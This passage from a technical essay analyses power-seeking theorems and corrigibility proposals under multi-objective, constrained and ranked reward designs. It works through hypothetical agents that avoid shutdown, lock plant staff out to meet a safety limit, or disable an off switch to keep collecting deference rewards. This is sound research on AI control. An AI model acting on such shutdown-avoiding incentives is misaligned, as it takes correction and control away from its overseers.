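In one example, a learning algorithm can explore the first room and three rooms to the right of it. A player who stays in the first room ends up with either nothing or a key. A player who leaves can also end up with a sword, or with a sword and a key. Turner and Tadepalli assume that the weights are positive and all different. They argue that if training produces a player who stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, because otherwise the player would have gone to get the sword. Swapping the two weights then produces a player who leaves.

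This swap is unnecessary for a learner that reliably finds the best inventory on the paper's list. Suppose a key is worth 5 and a sword is worth 2. The key alone scores 5, the sword alone scores 2, and both together score 7. Getting both requires leaving the room, so this learner leaves under either set of weights. The paper's argument fits a learner that goes after one item and doesn't discover that it can have both, but its conclusion holds even more strongly for the better learner.

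DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, behaves the same in this game whatever the weights are. It can't explore well enough to reach the first key, so it scores zero and never receives a reward for any item. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that can explore much more of the level, to be far easier to redirect.

The paper's ratio applies to an agent that maximizes the weighted reward and can reach the whole level. The first room contains a key, but the player has to leave the room to get a sword, a torch or an amulet. Swapping the key's weight with each of the other three turns every arrangement of the weights that favours staying into three that favour leaving, so at least three times as many arrangements favour leaving as favour staying. In an added example, one item has a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of −1, which gives four arrangements.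 The player may be content to stay if the key has the positive weight, but has to leave if any of the other three items has it.

When every possible final screen had its own reward, the guaranteed ratio was far higher. That ratio was the number of screens a player can see only by leaving divided by the number of other screens, rounded down. Restricting the reward to four weights reduces the ratio to 3.

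The result as stated has a small gap. Turner and Tadepalli claim it for all real weights, but the last line of their proof gives it only for positive ones. When they discuss trained learners, they also exclude the case where every item has weight zero. A learner with those weights gets no signal and tends to stay in the first room, and rearranging the weights doesn't change this because all four are zero.

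### When swapping the weights changes nothing

In Montezuma's Revenge, the key, the sword, the torch and the amulet each have their own weight, so rearranging the weights can make any of them the favourite. Suppose instead that shutdown is a compromise between two objectives, whose weights are positive and sum to 1. In this made-up example, shutdown has the features $(2,2)$, and the agent can survive in two ways, with features $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$.

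| Weights | Shutdown $(2,2)$ | Survival $(3,0)$ | Survival $(0,3)$ | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | Shutdown |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | Shutdown |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | Survival |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | Survival |

If the first weight is $w$, shutdown scores $2w + 2(1-w) = 2$, while the other two outcomes score $3w$ and $3(1-w)$. Shutdown is therefore best whenever both weights are below $2/3$. Swapping the weights keeps both below $2/3$, so the agent shuts down in the entire orbit, even though there are two ways to survive and only one way to shut down. The theorem doesn't apply because swapping the features leaves $(2,2)$ unchanged instead of turning it into $(3,0)$ or $(0,3)$.

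The theorems about rewards over states remain true here. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the scores are 2, 1.8 and 1.2. There are six ways to assign these scores to the three outcomes, and shutdown is best in only two of them. But some of these assignments give shutdown the score that belongs to $(3,0)$. If the features are facts about the environment, like the number of keys in an inventory, a designer can't reassign scores this way by changing the weights.

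If shutdown's features are changed to $(1,1)$, shutdown scores 1, while the better of the other two outcomes scores the larger of $3w$ and $3(1-w)$, which is always at least 1.5. The agent therefore avoids shutdown whatever the weights are. Yet $(1,1)$ is Pareto-undominated, since each of the other outcomes is worse on one objective. The straight line from $(3,0)$ to $(0,3)$ passes through $(1.5,1.5)$. A balanced outcome above this line is best for some weights, and one below it is never best. The policies that are best for at least one set of weights form what Hayes and colleagues call the convex hull. *gTLO* points out that methods using weighted sums can therefore miss some undominated policies. A designer who regards $(1,1)$ as a sensible compromise can't get the agent to choose it by adjusting the weights.

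Adding more objectives can strengthen or weaken the result. Suppose there are four objectives and four outcomes, one of which is shutdown, and each outcome scores 1 on a different objective and 0 on the others. Any four different positive weights can be assigned to the objectives in 24 ways, and shutdown is best in six of them. Now suppose instead that shutdown has the features $(1,1,1,1)$ and there are four ways to survive, each scoring 3 on a different objective and 0 on the others. With weights of 0.31, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.19, shutdown scores 1 and the best alternative scores $3 \times 0.31 = 0.93$, so the agent shuts down in all 24 arrangements. With only two objectives, the corresponding outcome $(1,1)$ was never chosen.

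Whether the power-seeking result holds therefore depends on which outcomes the adjustable weights can single out, and on whether rearranging the weights changes the choice from shutdown to another outcome. The number of objectives doesn't settle it. A thousand ways to survive count as one if they all have the same features, because any choice of weights gives them the same score.

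## Nonlinear combinations of objectives

An agent that scores each outcome by the lower of its two numbers chooses the compromise $(1,1)$, which scores 1, over $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$, which both score 0. No weighted sum with positive weights leads to this choice. The minimum is a nonlinear scalarization, meaning that it combines the numbers into a single score without using a weighted sum. Some researchers hope that rules like this will make AI systems safer.

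### The argument for safety

In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) start from the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI. Each requires an agent to consider several factors that may conflict. Vamplew and his co-authors show that utility functions can represent these frameworks, so they propose keeping utility functions but giving the agent several at once.

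A made-up example shows why it might matter how an agent combines its objectives. A robot can resist shutdown, which scores 10 on its task and 0 on deference to humans, or accept shutdown, which scores 1 on each. The robot resists if it ranks the options by the sum of their scores (10 against 2), but accepts if it ranks them by their lower score (0 against 1), and would still accept if resisting scored 1,000 on the task. A designer could get the same behaviour from a weighted sum by giving deference a large enough weight, but would have to know in advance the most task reward the robot could gain by resisting.

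This advantage depends on what the second objective rewards. If we swap the two rows, so that resisting yields $(1,1)$ and accepting yields $(10,0)$, the same rule makes the robot resist.

A drawback of the strict minimum is that it ignores improvements on every objective except the worst. In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) try to soften maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst objective is least bad. Their soft versions start from loss aversion, so a loss on one objective weighs more than an equal gain on another, but gains still matter. One version, "split-function exp-log loss aversion", learned faster in their benchmarks than an earlier method based on thresholds.

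To illustrate the general shape, suppose a positive value $x$ counts as $\ln(1+x)$ and a negative value $x$ counts as $1-e^{-x}$. An option worth $(-1,3)$ then scores $-1.72 + 1.39 = -0.33$, while $(0.5,0.5)$ scores $0.41 + 0.41 = 0.81$. Plain addition would rank the first option higher, with a total of 2 against 1.

Most published arguments for such rules concern trade-offs, not power. In their 2021 reply to Silver and his co-authors, Vamplew and colleagues object that weighted sums can miss good compromises like $(1,1)$. In a forum post on the same dispute, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley add that suitable weights can be hard to find even when they exist. On some problems in their work on side effects, they spent much more time tuning a single-objective agent to behave safely than tuning a multi-objective one. The 2024 overview *Multi-objective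 Reinforcement Learning* likewise focuses on conflicting values and stakeholders.

Two of Vamplew and colleagues' claims bear on power-seeking. First, they compare the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical superintelligent agent that enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources to make paperclips, to an agent imagined by Silver and his co-authors. That agent receives one point for each round pebble it collects, and so learns to quarry stone, found a pebble-collecting corporation and persuade people to help. Second, in their forum post, Vamplew and colleagues propose rewarding other objectives too, such as safety and obeying the law. That may well help, but because of what those objectives reward. For example, an agent that maximizes the lower of its pebble count and its paperclip count has two objectives and a nonlinear rule, but it still needs raw materials for both.

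The second claim is that an agent that tracks its objectives separately can notice when it faces an unfamiliar trade-off, and then ask a human or shut down safely. Vamplew and colleagues describe a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory, where the AI has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the AI can't reach anyone responsible, it may shut the system down. This would be valuable, but the agent shuts down because of a built-in default, which the theorems exclude. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers, and that having several objectives would not guarantee that it could be managed.

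One reader of the forum post asked what multi-objective learning offers beyond the obvious consequences of splitting the reward signal into channels. Vamplew gave three answers: a suitable scalar reward is hard to specify, the best trade-off is hard or impossible to learn from it, and the agent can't learn about rewards it isn't currently receiving. None implies that an agent with several objectives would seek less power.

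### Combining before or after averaging

When the results of an action are uncertain, a nonlinear rule needs one more decision from the designer. Let $\mathbf{G} = (G_1, \dots, G_k)$ be the total reward on each objective over one complete history, from the agent's first step to its last. With a scalarization $u$, the agent can maximize either of two quantities:

$$\text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})], \qquad \text{SER} = u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]).$$

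The expected scalarized return (ESR) combines the objectives within each history and then averages the results over histories. The scalarized expected return (SER) averages each objective over histories and then combines the averages. The two are equal when the objectives are combined by a weighted sum.

ESR and SER agents can disagree about shutdown. Suppose $u$ is the minimum of the two objectives and shutting down is worth $(0.4, 0.4)$, so both agents value it at 0.4. If the agent stays alive, a coin toss puts it permanently in a place worth $(1,0)$ or a place worth $(0,1)$. An ESR agent scores each place at 0, so it values survival at 0 and shuts down. An SER agent first averages the two places to $(0.5, 0.5)$, so it values survival at 0.5 and stays alive.

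SER makes most sense for choices that an agent repeats often enough for its actual results to approach the averages. Permanent shutdown happens only once, so ESR seems the more natural criterion for it. Vamplew and colleagues nevertheless count the ability to pursue SER as an advantage of vector-valued rewards. An agent that learns from a reward already combined into one number can only aim at ESR. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* describes agents that learn the value of each action on each objective and then combine these values. If the learned values are expected totals, as they usually are in reinforcement learning, these agents take expectations before combining the objectives, as SER does.

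ESR falls under Theorem A.13, which covers rules based on expected utility. Turner and Tadepalli allow an outcome to be a whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of states the agent passes through. An ESR agent assigns one number, $u(\mathbf{G})$, to each trajectory and maximizes the average of these numbers, which is ordinary expected utility maximization.

The theorem then counts a different set of variants, though. Suppose an agent either shuts down or spends two steps moving freely between states $X$ and $Y$. There is one trajectory with shutdown and four without it ($XX$, $XY$, $YX$ and $YY$), so the theorem guarantees a ratio of four to one in favour of survival. Without discounting, $XY$ and $YX$ have the same total rewards, so any rule based on totals must give them the same utility. If the utilities are otherwise all different, there are 60 ways to rearrange the five numbers, and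 only 6 of them keep $XY$ and $YX$ equal. No table of rewards for states could produce the other 54. Turner raised another problem on AXRP, which is that shutdown may have as many trajectories as survival if trajectories also record the agent's actions.

SER doesn't fit Theorem A.13. An SER agent that uses the minimum scores a guaranteed $(1,0)$ and a guaranteed $(0,1)$ at 0, but a coin toss between them at $1/2$. An expected-utility maximizer can't strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its results, because the average of two utilities never exceeds the larger one. However, the proof for tables with several columns covers SER agents if the swaps map the agent's whole set of options onto itself.

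### Which rules a scalar reward can express

Vamplew and colleagues report that Richard Sutton, a co-author of the paper they were answering, told them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a relevant theorem about when one scalar reward can replace several reward functions and a rule for combining them, in the same environment and with the same discount rate.

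Some scalar reward can always make a chosen policy optimal if that policy is deterministic and stationary, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. Skalse and Abate consider this too weak a requirement for replacing the original rule, because learning algorithms in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy. They require the scalar reward to rank *all* policies in the same order as the original rule.

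Under that requirement, their Theorem 1 shows that if any scalar reward works, some weighted sum of the original rewards also works. The result resembles John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Corollary 3 applies Theorem 1 to maximizing the lowest of the expected totals, which is SER with the minimum. No scalar reward can reproduce that ranking unless the same objective is lowest under every policy, in which case the others never affect the ranking. Similarly, scalar rewards can't reproduce rankings based on priorities or thresholds, apart from some trivial cases.

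Taking the minimum of the two objectives ranks the policies leading to $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ equally, and ranks a coin toss between them higher. No scalar reward gives this ranking. Under a scalar reward, the value of the coin toss is the average of the two policies' values, so if those are equal, the coin toss has the same value.

ESR rules have a related problem even with a single objective. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually model this caution by maximizing the expectation of a curved function of the total reward, such as its logarithm. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 2 shows that a designer can't build the curve into the reward for each step. If two reward functions rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, and the discount rate is at least 0.5, then one function's totals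 are a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. This restriction can disappear in an environment where some trajectories are impossible. For example, if the environment branches like a tree and each path ends at its own leaf, rewards can produce any transformation of the totals.

These results mean that one can't show that an agent with a nonlinear rule tends to stay alive by rewriting its rule as an equivalent reward over states and then applying the power-seeking theorems. They don't establish how such an agent behaves. The agent in the next example avoids shutdown more often than an agent with a scalar reward.

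### An agent that alternates

In a made-up example, an agent comes to a fork. One branch leads to permanent shutdown, and the other leads to two states, $X$ and $Y$. There, the agent can stay at either state or move back and forth between them. Shutdown, $X$ and $Y$ carry the rewards $(0.4,0.4)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in one of six possible orders. The agent cares about long-run average rewards and doesn't randomize at the fork.

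If the agent takes the minimum at each state, the balanced reward becomes 0.4 and the other two become 0. The result is an ordinary scalar reward. The agent goes to the state with 0.4, so it shuts down in two orders and survives in four.

If the agent instead maximizes the minimum of its long-run averages, alternating becomes worthwhile. An agent that alternates between $X$ and $Y$ averages $(0.5,0.5)$ and scores 0.5, while shutdown with $(0.4,0.4)$ scores 0.4.

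| Where $(0.4,0.4)$ is | Orders | Minimum at each state | Minimum of long-run averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 2 | Shutdown, 0.4 against 0 | Survival, 0.5 against 0.4 |
| $X$ or $Y$ | 4 | Survival, 0.4 against 0 | Survival, 0.4 against 0 |

In the second row, the agent stays at the balanced state, because alternating would average $(0.7,0.2)$ or $(0.2,0.7)$, which scores only 0.2. The agent therefore survives in all six orders. With a weighted sum, it would again survive in four. For example, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the three rewards are worth 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent shuts down only in the two orders where shutdown has reward $(1,0)$.

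The extra two orders come from combining the objectives after averaging over time. Averaging over chance has no effect, because the example has no randomness and each policy produces only one history. ESR and SER therefore agree here, as long as both apply the minimum to the long-run averages of a whole history.

Alternating between the two states is never strictly best here with a scalar reward, because it only averages their values. If the agent instead maximizes the minimum of the two objectives, alternating can score higher than staying in either state, since $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each provide the objective the other lacks. The agent must avoid shutdown to alternate, because it can't leave shutdown to visit another state.

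The result depends on the reward values and the scoring rule. If the balanced reward were $(0.6,0.6)$, alternation would lose to shutdown whenever shutdown carried that reward, and the count would return to four of six. An agent that scores each pattern by the *higher* of its two averages never does strictly better by alternating.

All of this assumes that the reward depends only on the state, as in Turner's theorems. Skalse and Abate let it depend on the action too. In their setting, a scalar reward of 1 for every move between $X$ and $Y$, and 0 for staying, makes alternation strictly best. For any deterministic stationary policy, the same method gives a scalar reward that makes it optimal.

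### Options that the theorems leave out

Several of Turner and colleagues' conditions cover only non-dominated options, so they leave out alternating between two states when the agent could also stay in either one. Proposition 6.6, Theorem 6.13 and Proposition 6.12, which compares POWER for agents that care about average reward, all have such conditions. Leaving out dominated options is harmless for a scalar reward, but an agent that combines objectives nonlinearly may choose one of them.

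In the fork, swapping shutdown and $X$ turns the pattern of staying in shutdown into the pattern of staying at $X$, and vice versa. The only other non-dominated pattern, staying at $Y$, shares no state with either. Theorem 6.13 therefore applies in both directions for a scalar reward, so neither pattern can be best more often than the other. This still holds when the agent takes the minimum at each state, where each pattern is best in two of the six orders. But when the agent takes the minimum of the long-run averages, staying at $X$ is best in two orders and shutdown is best in none, so the theorem's conclusion fails. The pattern omitted above, alternating between $X$ and $Y$, includes $X$ but not shutdown, so the swap changes its value.

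Applying the theorems to a nonlinear rule therefore requires matching the full set of visit distributions, including the dominated ones. This requirement can remove a guarantee, as in the earlier example where only the smaller side of the map allowed alternation. Proposition 6.9 already requires the options after one action to include a copy of every option after the other, but it counts only options from deterministic stationary policies.

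Corollary 6.14, the result about shutdown, holds with fewer complications. It applies to any agent that scores each long-run pattern by some function of the averages and picks the highest-scoring one. If staying in shutdown scores strictly higher than everything else, swapping the rewards of shutdown and $X$ gives staying at $X$ the score that shutdown had, and gives shutdown the lower score that $X$ had. Some pattern other than shutdown is then best. Every order that favours shutdown is therefore paired with one that favours survival. Adding alternation to the available patterns can turn orders that favour shutdown into ones that favour survival, but not the reverse.

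### Coin tosses and memory

That argument assumed the agent picks one branch at the fork, but an SER agent may prefer to choose at random. Suppose shutdown carries $(1,0)$, $X$ carries $(0.4,0.4)$ and $Y$ carries $(0,1)$. Staying at $X$ scores 0.4. If the agent shuts down with probability $1/2$ and otherwise goes to $Y$ and stays there, its expected averages are $(0.5,0.5)$, which score 0.5.

The same plan is best in all four orders where the balanced reward is at $X$ or $Y$. In the other two, the agent still survives for certain. Over the six orders, its average chance of survival is

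$$\frac{2 \times 1 + 4 \times \frac{1}{2}}{6} = \frac{2}{3},$$

compared with 1 when it couldn't randomize. The figure of $2/3$ is no accident. Once the agent can toss coins at the fork, it can divide its expected time among the three states in any proportions, so shutdown is no longer at a disadvantage and gets its one-third share. The coin doesn't tempt an ESR agent, because both of its results score 0, so that agent survives in all six orders.

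In a strict count, two of the six orders favour survival, four are ties, and none favours shutdown. Survival is therefore still favoured overall, but the agent shuts down half the time in the four tied orders.

An SER agent may not be able to keep to such a plan. Suppose shutdown remains available at every step and the agent replans each time, ignoring its past rewards and the histories that didn't happen. If the first toss doesn't lead to shutdown, the agent faces the same choice and tosses again. It almost certainly ends up in shutdown, with long-run averages of $(1,0)$ and a score of 0.

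An agent with a nonlinear objective may need memory even if it never randomizes. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that maximizes the lower of two reward totals and can choose, at any point, between a unit of one reward and a unit of the other. Its best choice may depend on what it has collected so far, so the best policy may not be stationary. Turner and colleagues consider only deterministic stationary policies, which is enough for a scalar reward because one of those policies is always optimal.

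An agent with a memory, or just a clock, can choose to survive at the fork when a deterministic agent without one would choose shutdown. Suppose shutdown again gives $(0.4,0.4)$, and the agent discounts the future with $\gamma = 0.65$, counting from the step after the fork. If it alternates between $X$ and $Y$, it spends about 61% of its discounted time in the first state it enters and 39% in the other, so it scores 0.394 and prefers shutdown. If it instead visits $X$, then $Y$, then $X$ again, and then stays at $Y$ forever, it spends $0.35 + 0.35 \times 0.65^2 \approx 0.498$ of its discounted time at $X$ and the rest at $Y$. It then scores 0.498 and prefers to survive. No deterministic stationary policy can do this, because the agent leaves $Y$ the first time and stays there the second.

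Memory can also make an agent accept shutdown later. In the earlier order, shutdown carries $(1,0)$ and $Y$ carries $(0,1)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and shutdown available at every step, the agent can spend seven steps at $Y$ and then shut down, which divides its discounted time into 52.2% at $Y$ and 47.8% in shutdown. This scores 0.478, more than the 0.4 from staying at $X$ forever. The agent therefore avoids shutdown only until it has collected enough of the second reward.

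Vamplew and colleagues describe a way to train a scalar agent on a nonlinear rule in tasks that end. The designers add a running total for each objective to the state that the agent sees. The agent receives no reward until the end, when it gets the combined score. They consider this a poor method because such a sparse reward slows learning, but it turns the nonlinear rule into a scalar reward over a larger set of states.

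The enlarged states make Turner's results harder to interpret. Being shut down with totals of $(3,1)$ is now a different terminal state from being shut down with totals of $(2,2)$, just as Pac-Man's game-over screens differed with the state of the board. Corollary 6.14 implies that the agent tends not to end up in any given one of these states, but it could still shut down almost every time. Permuting the rewards among these states also produces objectives that value $(3,1)$ above $(4,4)$, which no designer who wanted the higher minimum would choose.

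## Constraints, priorities and acceptable levels

Designers can also give an agent several objectives without combining them into one score. The agent can maximize one objective while keeping the others within limits. It can rank the objectives, so that each one only breaks ties left by those ranked above it. Or it can reach an acceptable level on every objective without maximizing any.

The standard model with limits is the constrained Markov decision process. It has a reward function $\mathbf{r}_0$ to maximize, further reward functions $\mathbf{r}_1, \dots, \mathbf{r}_k$, and a limit $c_i$ for each of these. If $\mathbf{f}$ is a policy's visit distribution, the agent solves

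$$\max_{\mathbf{f}} \; \mathbf{f}^{\top}\mathbf{r}_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{f}^{\top}\mathbf{r}_i \geq c_i \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, k.$$

A delivery robot might maximize the number of parcels it delivers while keeping its expected number of collisions below some figure. (Collisions then count as negative reward.)

An agent with a lexicographic ranking of objectives compares two policies on the first objective and considers the second only if they tie. The third arrangement, an aspiration, is a set $\mathcal{E}$ of acceptable totals, and the agent accepts any policy whose expected totals fall inside $\mathcal{E}$. The satisficer discussed earlier is similar, but it has a single objective and only a lower limit.

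The constrained problem is close to maximizing a weighted sum of rewards. If the agent can randomize, there are weights $\lambda_i \geq 0$ for which the best permitted policy also maximizes $\mathbf{r}_0 + \lambda_1\mathbf{r}_1 + \dots + \lambda_k\mathbf{r}_k$. But the right weights can change when we rearrange the rewards in $\mathbf{r}_0$, so we can't fix the weights once and then count permutations of the resulting scalar reward.

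### Limits that move and limits that stay

Whether the power-seeking results apply depends on what happens to the limits when we permute the objective. Suppose an agent can bring about shutdown or any of three outcomes in which it survives. Each outcome has a reward and an amount of harm, and the agent maximizes reward among outcomes with harm of at most 5. The four (reward, harm) pairs are $(4,9)$, $(3,2)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,0)$.

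If we permute whole pairs, the limit moves with the objective. The agent always chooses the outcome that carries $(3,2)$, which is shutdown in 6 of the 24 arrangements. The limit rules out one outcome in every arrangement, and in some arrangements that outcome is shutdown. The proof for tables with several columns covers this agent because its choice depends only on the options' vector values. The proof also covers lexicographic agents and agents with aspirations, as long as the way they break ties doesn't depend on which outcome is which.

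Now suppose each outcome has a fixed amount of harm, which the designers measure correctly. Shutdown is harmless, so it is always permitted, but some of the other outcomes are not. Only the rewards can be reassigned among the outcomes. If the limit permits $m$ of the three surviving outcomes and the four rewards are all different, shutdown is best when its reward is the highest among the $m+1$ permitted outcomes.

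| Surviving outcomes permitted | Arrangements where shutdown is best, out of 24 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 12 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 24 | 1 |

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem still applies, but only to the options that the limit allows. If the limit allows two ways to survive, the ratio is two to one, however many others it rules out.

If we don't know which outcomes the limit permits, we can average. Suppose it permits each surviving outcome independently with probability $1/2$. The chance that shutdown is best is then

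$$\frac{1}{8}\cdot 1 + \frac{3}{8}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{3}{8}\cdot\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{1}{4} = \frac{15}{32} \approx 0.47,$$

compared with 0.25 without a limit. For $n$ surviving outcomes, each permitted with probability $p$, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{n+1}}{(n+1)\,p}.$$

A limit that forbids half of the surviving outcomes does little to favor shutdown when the agent has many of them. With a thousand surviving outcomes and $p = 1/2$, shutdown is best only about 0.2% of the time. Raising that figure to 63% requires lowering $p$ to 0.001, where the limit permits one surviving outcome on average.

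The right way of counting depends on how the designers might go wrong. Permuting whole pairs includes objectives that class shutdown as harmful and seizing control as harmless. Nobody would write such an objective on purpose, but a poor measure of harm could produce one by accident. Holding the measure of harm fixed assumes that the designers get the limit right and only the reward wrong.

### When a limit requires power

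So far, shutdown has always met the limit, but a safety limit can also rule out doing nothing. In another made-up example, an AI system helps run a chemical plant, and its designers require at least a 0.99 chance of a year without an accident. The chance is 0.95 if the system leaves the staff in charge and 0.995 if it locks them out and runs the plant itself.

Only taking control meets the limit, whatever the system's task reward is, so the system seeks control under every rearrangement of that reward. The incentive comes from the limit itself. An agent that can randomize has a little more freedom. If it takes control with probability $q$, the overall chance of a safe year is $0.95 + 0.045q$, so $q$ must be at least $8/9$ for that chance to reach 0.99.

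The outcome depends on where the designers set the limit. At 0.95 or below, the system may leave the staff in charge. Above 0.995, it can't meet the limit, and the designers have to specify what it does then.

Another approach is to compare each action with inaction, for instance by forbidding the system to lower the chance of a safe year by more than 0.01. Inaction always satisfies this constraint, but taking control does too, so the choice between them depends on the task reward.

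Putting safety first in a strict ranking is worse in this case. If the first objective is the chance of a safe year, the agent prefers 0.995 to 0.95 and takes control, even where a limit of 0.95 would let it do nothing. It would take control even for a gain of 0.0001. Unless two policies tie exactly on the first objective, the lower objectives have no effect and the agent maximizes the first.

A strict ranking nonetheless appeals to people who never want safety traded for other goals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for non-Archimedean utilities, in which no amount of a lesser good makes up for the loss of a greater one. Such a ranking works better if its first objective takes only a few values, such as whether the agent asked for permission, because many policies then tie on it.

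### Nayebi's ranked utilities

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses this plan to build a corrigible agent, one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi takes five criteria from Soares and colleagues: the agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent shutdown, doesn't cause its own shutdown, builds only successors that meet the same standard, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

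His basic setting is a one-round off-switch game. The agent can act immediately, which disables the switch, or turn itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, a human who may have different information approves the action or switches the agent off. The agent can also send the human a message.

Five utilities score each round. The weights in this table are an added example, for a task utility between −1 and 1.

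| Weight | Utility | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or turning itself off |
| 5 | Switch access | 0 if the switch stays as likely to work as before, otherwise down to −1 |
| 4 | Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 |
| 3 | Low impact | 0 if a set of side measures doesn't change, otherwise down to −1 |
| 1 | Task | Between −1 and 1 |

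Although Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, the agent maximizes the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$. If the task utility lies between $-B$ and $B$, his Theorem 1 requires

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5,$$

where $c_{\min}$ is the smallest possible impact penalty. The example weights meet these conditions if that penalty is a full point. An agent that waits but lies, has the greatest possible impact and does its task as badly as possible scores $7 - 4 - 3 - 1 = -1$. One that acts at once, but is otherwise perfect, scores $-7 + 4 + 1 = -2$. So the best agent always waits. Similar comparisons show that it tells the truth and keeps its impact at zero, assuming that some truthful message makes this possible.

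Large weights aren't necessary because waiting raises the deference score by two points. If deference could improve by arbitrarily small amounts, no fixed weights would reproduce a strict ranking.

The agent therefore still has a scalar objective, which seems to conflict with Nayebi's Proposition 1, that no single scalar reward can satisfy all five criteria across a certain class of environments. In that class, shutdown is worth 0, catastrophic states have positive reward, and the agent can rewrite its reward to a constant more than twice as high as any genuine one. An agent that maximizes reward there resists shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than 0. The proof does not rule out a scalar that directly rewards waiting, as the weighted sum does. The game in Theorem 1 also has no action that rewrites the reward. In a version published in 2026, Nayebi adds a side measure that penalizes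 the agent for changing its own utilities.

The agent avoids the power-seeking tendency because the designers chose which move earns the deference point. If we swap the scores for waiting and acting immediately but keep the weights, the agent disables the switch. Keeping the five utilities separate mainly makes the design easier to inspect.

The theorem proves only that the agent always waits for an answer. It doesn't prove that the agent would choose to shut down when asked. If the answer is to switch off, the rules of the game switch the agent off without giving it a chance to refuse.

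Corrigibility also doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi gives an example in which the task utility is −2 if the action goes ahead and −1 if the human stops it. A corrigible agent with a human who approves everything ends up with −2. To prove that the human benefits on balance, Nayebi has to assume that shutting down is worth at least 0 on average and that the human switches the agent off whenever continuing has the lower expected value.

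### Deferring over many rounds

Nayebi extends the result to agents that act over many rounds and learn their utilities imperfectly. Successors meet the standard because he stipulates that they inherit the same utilities.

A reader of Nayebi's forum post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* objected that an agent maximizing expected values in strict order would attend only to its first priority unless it were certain about that one. Nayebi replied that the four safety utilities are one-step tests. He concluded that discounting never works against them, because waiting satisfies the first one in every round, whatever happens later. The reader accepted this for the formal model, but thought it would be hard to make a real AI system short-sighted about exactly those four things.

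The reply leaves out that the agent adds up its safety scores over time. An agent that earns a point for deferring in every round has a reason to keep running so that it can keep deferring. With the example weights, truthful waiting earns $7 + 4 = 11$ per round, leaving the task aside. Suppose the human is about to switch the agent off, and that the safety scores are 0 after shutdown, which Nayebi's definitions do not specify. If the agent waits, it earns 11 and then nothing. If it disables the switch, it loses at most $7 + 5 + 3 - 4 = 11$ in this round and can then earn 11 in every later round. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the later rounds are worth 99, for a total of at least 88. The agent therefore disables the switch once and defers in every later round.

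Nayebi's Theorem 3 excludes such cases by requiring the agent to care very little about the future. Each safety margin, meaning the least that the agent gains by correcting one kind of violation, has to exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5).$$

Suitable weights can achieve this only if the discount rate $\gamma$ is below $1/9$, which is stricter than Nayebi's upper bound of $1/3$. The margin for low impact is at most $\alpha_4$, and the sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$ because the three weights ranked above $\alpha_4$ are all larger. So $\alpha_4$ has to exceed $8\alpha_4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which requires $\gamma < 1/9$. A reward two rounds away then counts for less than an eightieth of a reward now.

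For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards but doesn't work out a clipped version. Scaling every reward down by the same factor doesn't help, because it shrinks both sides of the inequality by that factor. He also hopes for methods that would automatically widen the gaps between weights as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but by the argument above, no choice of weights is enough.

For a fixed number of rounds, the chance of a violation grows only linearly with errors in learning and planning, as Nayebi stresses. But his bound multiplies the error by $1 + \gamma^{-1} + \dots + \gamma^{-(T-1)}$ for $T$ rounds. With $\gamma < 1/9$ and ten rounds, this factor is more than $9^9$, or about 387 million, so the bound is useful only if the error is almost zero.

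The guarantee of benefit to the human is weaker still. It requires the expected task utility in the worst safe case to be at least $B$. Since $B$ is also the maximum, that utility must equal $B$, and the formula then allows no error.

The one-round theorem still holds. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites Nayebi's design as an alternative to earlier work on the off-switch game, in which an agent accepts shutdown because it is unsure what humans want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead modifies a given goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. It claims to meet all the criteria of Soares and colleagues except the one about successors, which an extension addresses. Both designs, like Nayebi's, build acceptance of human control into the objective instead of expecting it to emerge from having several objectives.

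### Aspirations

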